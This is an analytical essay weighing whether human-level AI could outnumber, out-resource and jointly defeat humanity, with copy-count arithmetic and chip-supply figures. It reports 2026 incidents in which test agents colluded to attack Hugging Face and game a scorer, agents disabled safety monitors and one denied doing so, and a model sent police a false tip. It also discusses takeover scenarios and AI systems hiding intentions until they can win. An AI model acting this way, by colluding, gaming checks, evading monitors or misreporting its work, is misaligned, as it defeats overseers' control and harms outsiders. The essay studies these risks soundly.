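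Aliens can plan, though, so they might come only in response to something. If that were signs of technology, the relevant record would begin with strong radio broadcasts, about a century ago. The likely bound would then be ln(10)/100, or 1 in 43 a year, which rules out almost thing. There has also been little time for a response. Radio signals and spacecraft cannot travel faster than light, so only aliens within 50 light years could have detected a broadcast from a century ago and already arrived. That region contains roughly 2,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

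On the other hand, distant observers could have detected oxygen in Earth's atmosphere long before humans existed. Aliens who wanted a living planet have had hundreds of millions of years to take this one. Their absence suggests that none live nearby, or that those who do have no interest in Earth, so the footnote's conclusion is reasonable.

Human minds simulated in software would be another candidate. They would have human abilities by definition and could be as easy to copy as AI systems, but nobody knows how to make one. AI differs from aliens and simulated minds because large companies are openly trying to build it and have made rapid progress.

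### Gorillas and a second species

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but whether they survive now depends on what people do with their forests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses this as a warning in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His "gorilla problem", which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes, is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. As an argument, it has two premises:

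1. Humans control the gorillas' future because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines may become substantially more intelligent than humans.

If both are true, humans could end up in the gorillas' position. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, developed a similar idea in 2020 under the name of the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he defends the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

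1. People build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. The systems are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with ours.
4. Such systems gain control of humanity's future.

Both arguments are about machines that surpass humans, so they do not directly support Karnofsky's claim about human-level AI. Grace and Young (2024) come closer in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, where they attribute human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities". If coordination is enough, human-level systems might dominate humans by working together better than humans do.

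Intelligence alone does not bring dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, but they do not rule gnats or have more control over their environment than gnats do. A supporter of the second-species argument can reply that elephants cannot invent pesticides. Humans can develop new technology and pass it on, an ability no other living species has to a comparable degree. This reply saves the argument but leaves it with only one supporting example.

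That single example may not be about individual intelligence. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who struggles all day to fetch water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across an ocean. The American's advantage comes from a society that has accumulated discoveries for thousands of years. Likewise, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. On this view, a machine as intelligent as one person would have about as much power as one person, and perhaps less if it had no money, legal rights or job.

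This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman machine would quickly take over. It is weaker against a rival set, which would itself be a society. Grace guesses that AI systems would absorb humanity's stored knowledge and coordinate better than people do. They would still need people to give them access to property and positions of authority, or a way to get these without permission.

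### Whether rivals can coexist

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reject the idea that a more intelligent species naturally exterminates a less intelligent one, because many species live side by side and some cannot live without each other. The only example they know of is humans. As an example of the reverse, they cite plants, which changed the atmosphere when they diversified in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

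According to the essay, one species causes another's extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and AI currently does none of these. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. The essay concludes that a mutually beneficial relationship is far more likely than competition.

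The Devonian example shows that a species can be destructive without being intelligent, but it gives no reason to think that intelligent species are safe. The argument from dependence is better, though it holds only while AI depends on people. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI system might decide to kill people if machines did all the mining, shipping, construction and chip manufacturing. They think this is a long way off, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards it.

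Horses illustrate what can happen when a useful partner becomes replaceable. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, when farms and cities relied on them. After tractors and lorries replaced them, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. People were not hostile to horses, and the species survived, but horses had no influence over the decline.

The second-species argument predicts that humans would lose control of their future, not necessarily that they would die out, just as gorillas still exist but do not control theirs. Peaceful coexistence in nature is therefore a good reply to the claim that superior rivals always exterminate the rest, but a weak reply to worries about disempowerment.

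Colonial history is more encouraging. Grace and Young note that stronger countries have not usually wiped out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, most conquests were not existential catastrophes, even for the conquered societies.

Counting the colonies that became independent can overstate how often colonised peoples recovered, because some lost their languages, land and institutions for good. Independence can also take a very long time and fail to restore what existed before. Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after Tenochtitlan fell, but the Aztec state did not return. Colonial rulers also depended on local workers and soldiers, grew old, and had to answer to people at home who could come to see the empire as wrong or too expensive. AI systems might have none of these weaknesses.

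### Which history counts

Karnofsky presents a human-level rival as almost unheard of, but a historian might say the opposite. Groups of people with greater numbers and better weapons have attacked other groups for thousands of years and destroyed many of them. In the computer model of Old World states mentioned earlier, growing neighbours annexed about 70% of the states that fell. On this reading, human-level rivals are one of the most common dangers a society faces, and a rival would be new only if it threatened everyone at once.

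Both descriptions are accurate, because they refer to different classes.

| Class | Known cases | What happened to the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Planners who attack another society | Very many, including Cortés | Often lost their state; most peoples survived |
| A human species that spreads into another's territory | A few, including *Homo sapiens* in Neanderthal Europe | Disappeared, for reasons still in dispute |
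| Organisations that are more capable than any individual | Every large company and state | Some suffered great harm; humanity survived |
| Planners united against all of humanity, with the means to win | None | No record |

The history of attackers in general gives plenty of evidence that human-level planners can be dangerous. But some attackers were divided, some expeditions failed, and some conquered peoples regained their freedom, so this history does not suggest that defeat is usually permanent. AI is one of very few candidates for a rival to all of humanity, as Karnofsky says, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how often such a rival would win.

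It would be a mistake to take the rarity from the narrow class and the evidence of danger from the broad one. The conquests that suggest a human-level rival would be deadly also suggest that such a rival would not be unusual. Karnofsky can still use them to show how a smaller force might prevail, or what happens when one side falls far behind in weapons. But they can't be used to estimate how often a rival would succeed if it had no human members, needed no human society to return to, and faced all of humanity.

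Karnofsky's premise that there are few candidates therefore still holds, provided that "candidate" means a rival to humanity as a whole. It is less clear that a rival would need greater numbers and resources than humanity. *Homo sapiens* may have replaced the Neanderthals without a common plan, and Cortés won with a tiny force because others fought for him. A rival with both advantages would be dangerous for the reasons Karnofsky gives, but one that fell short might also succeed if people were divided enough.

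## Whether human-level AI could outnumber and out-resource humanity

The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario have human-level abilities but start with no bodies, money or territory. Their advantage is that there are so many of them. Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level system its developer could run, then argues that so many skilled workers could acquire what they lacked.

### Karnofsky's count

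Developers train an AI system once, at great expense, and can then run many copies of it fairly cheaply. Karnofsky takes his figures for both steps from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which used estimates of the human brain's computing power as a guide. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives in about 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

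10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is 317 million copy-years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of that. In one respect this percentage is too low, because software can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If each copy worked at a person's pace, 317 million of them would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion employees.

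Both inputs are assumptions. Karnofsky puts the computing power needed to run each copy at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training figure is ten times her central estimate of what a developer could afford in 2036. Changing only the running figure to her central estimate would cut the count to 32 million. But Karnofsky says that using her central assumptions throughout would raise the count, because they imply a larger training run at a later date. His method therefore has the odd consequence that a developer can run more copies if human-level AI takes more computing power to train.

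A developer who rented the hardware might also have no money left after training to run the system. The delay would probably be short, since investors would have good reason to fund running a system that could do most office work.

### The same calculation with today's figures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. That was the largest training run Epoch had published an estimate for by September 2025, and it is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's. By his figure for the computation each copy needs, the same amount of computation would run about 160,000 copies for a year.

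Today's models may need much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. People think at about 380 words a minute, which Epoch converts to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight a second. To match that pace, GPT-5 would need between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second. However, it typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At the top of that range, it needs slightly more computing power than Karnofsky assumed.

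| Training run, FLOP | Running cost, FLOP per second | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹² (GPT-5 at human thinking speed) | 16 million |

For a single training run, the count varies a thousandfold with the running cost. Grok 4 also cannot do everything a remote worker can, so its copy-years are not years of human-level work.

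The amount of computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2030. It may not continue, because the world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If training runs grew at that slower rate, they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in late 2033, still before Karnofsky's date.

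### The world's stock of chips

Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's total AI computing power above 15 million. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put it at around 20 million.

Epoch estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for some 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At the same efficiency, all the AI chips in the world, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would provide about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day, or 4.8 × 10²¹ per second. As a rough estimate, they could run about 48 million copies at once if each needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes. That is roughly 1% of the working-age population. Running 317 million would take nearly seven times as many chips,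 and in Karnofsky's scenario one developer has them all.

No developer is close to that position. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and scientific software probably use much of the rest. The leading companies' share could rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding quickly.

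Counting arithmetic operations also misses part of the growth. An agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) has to keep a long record of its work available, so the speed and size of a chip's memory can limit it more than the chip's arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory. By this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

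The index measures potential output, and the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that in a check with one model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch expects growth to slow. By its index, a GB300 can do the work of eight of the older H200s, but a next-generation chip should do only about 2.2 times the work of a GB300.

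### From chips to workers

In 2025, Epoch estimated the number of OpenAI's "digital workers" from the roughly 19 trillion tokens GPT-5 produced each day. Dividing that total by the 240,000 tokens of a human working day gives 80 million workers, but a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a human one. Dividing instead by the tokens GPT-5 uses on eight hours' worth of software tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and called the calculation speculative.

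An older method, closer to Karnofsky's, divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same OpenAI hardware is equivalent to about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of Epoch's median. Nobody knows how much computing power a brain has, and a language model need not work like a brain, so the token method is probably the better guide to present systems.

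Li and Bye (2026) give a newer, industry-wide estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They estimate that these chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

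The upper figure is more than half of Karnofsky's 317 million, years before 2036. This is good evidence that his number was not absurdly high, at least for all developers combined. It is weaker evidence about human-level AI, because the first system to reach that level might cost much more to run than today's models.

That cost would probably fall soon. Epoch finds that the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If human-level AI followed the same trend, a developer who could afford a million copies one year could afford 13 million the next without spending more. But progress on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games may not carry over to everything a remote worker does.

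### How close the workers are to human level

The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes successfully half the time. Length means how long the task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days.

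METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because its current tasks are not suited to measuring them. A system that has reached this limit might have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, it would reach a working month by mid-2027 and a working year by mid-2028. These dates are extrapolations beyond what METR can yet measure.

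A worker who fails half the time would not keep most jobs. METR therefore also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In its original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Part of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. If a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its chance of finishing a task falls with length in the same way as a species' chance of survival. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be

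16 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 5 hours

and its 99% horizon would be only 14 minutes.

Large numbers can make up for some of this. If ten copies attempt a task independently and each has a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99.9% of the time. This helps when the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that can be tested. It helps much less in a conflict with humans, where the first failure might alert them.

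OpenAI's agents multiply what their supervisors can get done, but they do not yet work independently. In September 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz quoted the company's finding that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully over the previous six months had required human intervention.

### Counting agents at work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on its most-used internal platform. This is about a thousandth of Li and Bye's lower estimate for the industry.

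An agent is one running session of a model, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic has gained 30,000 employees. One engineer may start several agents for a single job and have some of them check the others, and an agent that is waiting for an answer still counts as running. But an agent can work through the night and may finish some tasks much faster than a person.

If each of the 30,000 agents did as much per hour as an employee and ran all week, they would replace 30,000 × 168/40, or 126,000, people on 40-hour weeks. If only one in ten did work that a person would otherwise have done, and half of that work had to be repeated, the number would fall to 6,300. Comparing the number of agents with a human population therefore requires a measure of their useful work, even when estimates are in the millions.

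### Limits on growth

Karnofsky regards several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could do research that lets existing hardware run more copies. The added copies could then earn more and do more research, so the population might grow explosively into the billions.

The first part of this process depends on the supply of chips. AI systems with plenty of money could outbid other customers for existing chips, but the total number of chips would still limit them. Memory is already the bottleneck, and new factories take years to build.

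Earnings per copy might also fall as the number of copies grew. Epoch estimates that an hour of debugging, for which a software engineer earns $50 to $100, would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. That saving gives companies a strong reason to use AI, but competition between them would push prices down towards what the AI costs. A hundred million copies could do a huge amount of work without each earning an engineer's salary, and by default their owners would receive the money.

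The research part is harder to dismiss because it does not need new chips, but it is limited by how well the work divides. If 5% of a research project has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 100 workers can finish it about 17 times faster than one, but a million only about 20 times faster. Epoch argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress in AI could depend on how well they divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Karnofsky's count of the labour that might be available does not measure how quickly it could produce new technology.

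### Chips, power and human hands

Even a billion copies of a human-level AI would own nothing at first. They would run on people's machines, use electricity from grids that people operate, and rely on technicians to replace failed parts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

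Production of AI chips is concentrated too. An advanced AI chip needs a processor made with the most precise manufacturing methods, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and specialised packaging that joins them. Epoch AI found that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, by value, in 2025. A population of AI systems that lost access to the factories that make these parts would shrink as its hardware failed. If a tenth of the chips broke down each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after ten years.

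In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economist Noah Smith writes that to become independent of humans, AI systems would have to control an automated supply chain that includes mining, refining, chip factories, data centres and robot manufacturing. They could then reproduce without people. Smith takes this possibility seriously but does not consider it immediate. He calls robotics "still fairly rudimentary" and expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world "for years to come". He also thinks AI would need technical changes, such as a longer memory, before it could survive permanently on its own.

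The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Most stay in one place and repeat a few movements, and they rely on people for installation and repair. They cannot replace the billions of people who dig, build, drive and mend things. This could change faster than one would expect from the number of factories, because better software can improve existing robots. RAND warns that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots in ordinary use serve a hostile AI system.

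Smith's timing weakens Karnofsky's claim for the next few years, but not for 2036, the date in his example. Smith's timing also applies to AI systems that operate without any human help. Local warriors made up almost all of Cortés's force, and AI systems might likewise use people for physical work, whether those people agreed to help, were deceived or did not know who employed them.

A catastrophe might also happen without AI systems out-resourcing humanity. Smith now worries most about a person using AI to create an engineered pandemic. Human-level AI would make such an attack more dangerous, but the attacker would be a person rather than a rival group of AI systems, so this danger is closer to the human-made threats discussed earlier.

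### RAND's study of extinction

The physical limits matter most if AI systems try to kill everyone. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues examined this case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He explains in Scientific American that they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their findings on three scenarios.

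| Scenario | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Unable to determine whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate, extreme warming of the planet | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would be instrumental in it |

For nuclear war, the team considered governments that give AI a role in launch decisions, AI systems that deceive leaders into a strike, and AI systems that gain control without permission. The warming scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, but the danger came from the gases, and AI was only one possible way to produce them.

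Two of the four capabilities that RAND considers necessary depend on resources: control of key physical systems and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Having many copies of an AI would not by itself provide either. In the pathogen scenario, RAND expects the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down as people died.

RAND concludes that even an attacker determined to cause human extinction would face considerable obstacles. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. RAND also notes that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

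The finding is less reassuring than it seems because the hypothesis covered only conclusive threats, and a threat can be serious without being conclusive. The scenarios also rely on known kinds of weapons and chemicals, whereas the AI systems Karnofsky describes could develop new technology.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that humans would lose control first, and that AI systems could then keep people working until machines could replace them. If so, dependence on human maintainers would delay extinction but not prevent it. The reply assumes that AI systems could take control while they still needed people, which RAND's study leaves open.

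The same dependence is a weaker obstacle to disempowerment than to extinction, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. RAND tested only complete extinction, so its results do not show whether AI could defeat humanity in Karnofsky's broader sense.

### Switching off the servers

If AI systems depend on machines that people own, the obvious defence is to turn the machines off. This should be easier because the hardware is concentrated. Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so a few governments and companies could shut down most of it.

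Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for hostile AI systems, but he does not find this very comforting. He thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself, especially if the systems people relied on for help were on its side. He also thinks AI systems would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, so people might not know they needed to act until it was too late.

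His reply is plausible but speculative. It assumes that AI systems would have the time and skill to prepare, and that their owners would have little chance to notice. Current systems make mistakes and need frequent help, which would make long preparations hard to hide. More reliable systems would make fewer mistakes, and their owners would have less reason to watch them.

Shutting AI down would also do more harm as people relied on it more. Smith points out that tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines run on software, and he expects AI to write nearly all of it before long. He cites an Anthropic trial in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming tool scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who wrote the code by hand. If such skills decline for a decade, there may be too few programmers left to keep the machines running without AI. People could still switch off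 the servers, but that might endanger their food supply.

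## Whether AI systems would form one rival side

A hundred million AI systems working for different employers would be a workforce, and would become a rival side only if they acted together against humans. Karnofsky mostly assumes they would, because he wants to know what would happen next, but he also gives some reasons to expect it and answers several objections.

### Why AI systems might act together

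In a reply to a reader, Karnofsky wrote that it was unclear whether AI systems would share many goals, or coordinate more easily with each other than with humans. He thought both were reasonably likely if developers built the systems in very similar ways. Copies of one model are the clearest case, since they had the same training. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may be more like each other than like people.

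He also compares AI systems to people before a revolution. Opponents of a government seldom attack it alone, because they would lose, but they may quickly join a revolt once they think enough others will. Suppose each of 1,000 AI systems would join an attack only if it expected at least 600 others to join. If they all expect 500, none acts and they all look harmless, but if some event raises their estimates to 600, they all join.

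Copies of one model might not need to communicate to coordinate, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Human conspirators can't do this, and they also have to worry about informers. If each of 1,000 conspirators independently had a 0.5% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that nobody would is 0.995^1000, or less than 1%. The choices of identical copies are not independent, so perhaps none would inform. But this similarity also helps defenders, since a developer who finds a harmful aim in one copy has probably found it in all of them.

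### Different goals

Similar training might give AI systems the same kind of goal without giving them a shared goal. For example, if two copies of a model each had the goal of keeping itself running, they might compete for the same chips.

AI systems will also work for rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, expect companies to want AI workers that promote the company's success, often at the expense of other companies. They give this as a reason why AI systems will come into conflict with humans, but it is also a reason to expect conflict between AI systems. One reader of Karnofsky's post suggested that if powerful systems pursued their goals relentlessly, even a small difference between those goals might end their cooperation.

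However, allies need only one aim in common. Tlaxcala and Cortés wanted different things, but they allied to defeat the Aztecs. AI systems with different goals might all want to avoid being switched off, and could agree to share whatever they gained. Their alliance might break down after they had defeated humans, but that would be too late to help. A war between AI systems would not necessarily help people either, just as human wars seldom help animals. Different goals would protect people mainly if the systems turned against each other while humans could still take advantage of it.

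### The balance of power

If many companies and governments have AI, the defenders' systems might stop the attackers'. The AI scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in an interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI system that tries to manipulate them. The assistants would block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

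Karnofsky thinks the balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI and military technology. He does not think that balance would protect humans if AI systems collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. His reply assumes that the defenders' AI systems would change sides, which is the point in dispute.

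A simple calculation shows how much loyal systems could matter. Let H be humanity's strength and A the combined strength of all AI systems. A share a of the AI systems attacks, a share b defends humanity, and the rest stay out of it. If strength simply adds up, the attackers win when

aA > H + bA

which rearranges to

a − b > H/A

If AI systems are weaker than humanity, the attackers lose even if every system joins them. If AI systems are twice as strong as humanity, the attackers' share of them has to exceed the defenders' by 50 percentage points. If they are ten times as strong, a lead of just over 10 points is enough. As AI systems become stronger, the outcome depends less on people's own strength and more on which side has more AI systems.

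Hostile systems might also keep each other in check, so that none could defeat humanity. Cappelen and colleagues accept that people could survive this way but doubt that the balance would last, because the systems' relative strength would keep changing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days investigating what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

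The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

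The agents divided up the work. One of them gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had work that traced back to it. The agents also set rules for shared equipment, although they sometimes came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. During the attack, 533 agents were active on their message board. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part.

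This is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves without human direction. Each agent had its own task, but a shared obstacle was enough to make them cooperate, and some put the group's success before their own. This weakens the objection that AI systems wouldn't form one side because they have different goals.

The incident is weaker evidence about cooperation between different companies' systems. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have carried that habit into a setting where nobody wanted it.

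These findings do not show that the agents had an aim against humanity. They cheated to pass a test, and when they tried to hide it, they were usually trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". But the investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

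Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems to share a goal that lasts beyond a single task and makes humans their opponents. The July agents showed much of the necessary coordination but no sign of such a goal, and their actions showed that agents can harm outsiders without one.

### What developers have reported since

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" while working under reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security.

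OpenAI disclosed two further cases in October, neither of which involved agents working together. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents, on separate coding jobs three days apart, disabled or weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour. One had apparently interpreted an instruction not to send messages too broadly. The other told a programmer that it had not removed its monitor, although it had. OpenAI does not yet know whether such agents are overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. A tendency to evade monitoring would be more worrying, because many copies could share it without communicating.

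Anthropic published a report on its own models the same month. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes how a Claude model under evaluation used a real website to send the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system classified it as spam. The model had been asked to produce examples of using web pages, and its instructions did not expressly forbid submitting forms. Exame notes that such cases do not by themselves show a general intention to deceive. In a separate simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Researchers chose the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate does not describe ordinary use.

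These reports suggest that models from several companies can fail in similar ways, as one would expect from similar training. A shared flaw could make it easier for systems to act alike, but it does not mean that they are working together.

Outsiders can check only part of what developers report. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's August assessment. They worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

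Experts generally agree that current chatbots are not plotting against humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

Much of the evidence about the July agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If the claims are right, investigators will find it harder to tell whether agents are following a shared plan or making the same mistake.

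### Whether warning signs would unite people

People might see a takeover coming and unite against it, since it would be bad for almost everyone. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. His reason is that revolutions also have warning signs and still spread quickly. In 2022 he imagined people occasionally catching individual systems trying to lie, steal or exploit security flaws, while the world went on using AI.

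Events in 2026 have so far fitted that description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The breach led to calls for tighter oversight in the United States and elsewhere, but President Trump has urged the industry to police itself.

According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident could lead to a ban on more powerful AI only if it was large, AI was clearly responsible, and people believed that a small change to the system could not have prevented it. They give the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, as a precedent. By contrast, cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or most of the machines that pollute.

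AI was clearly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack was small by these standards, and better isolation of the agents might have prevented it. It is therefore more likely to lead to better isolation than to a ban. A much larger accident would be a stronger argument for a ban, but it would also be less likely and more harmful.

The 2026 incidents count somewhat against Karnofsky's picture of AI systems that wait until they can win. Agents misbehaved repeatedly when they had little to gain, which gave their developers a chance to study the problem. More capable systems might wait longer.

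### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that AI systems are a separate population with its own interests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously while remaining tools. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

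Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products and other organisations then have to change how they work, which took decades with earlier technologies. They expect this to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, since people decide what the system has access to. People would expect a system to prove reliable in less important decisions before letting it make important ones, so a system that misunderstood its goals should fail before it could do much damage. Engineers can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, none of which requires it to have the right goals.

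Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that people were already adopting AI quickly and often carelessly, even in medicine and law. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with several of the scenario's authors. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general systems existed, but that such systems would not be normal if companies deployed them in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions.

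Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how soon such systems will arrive and how people will use them. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare arguments about existential risk made in podcast interviews, and similarly found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. More evidence could in principle settle such disagreements.

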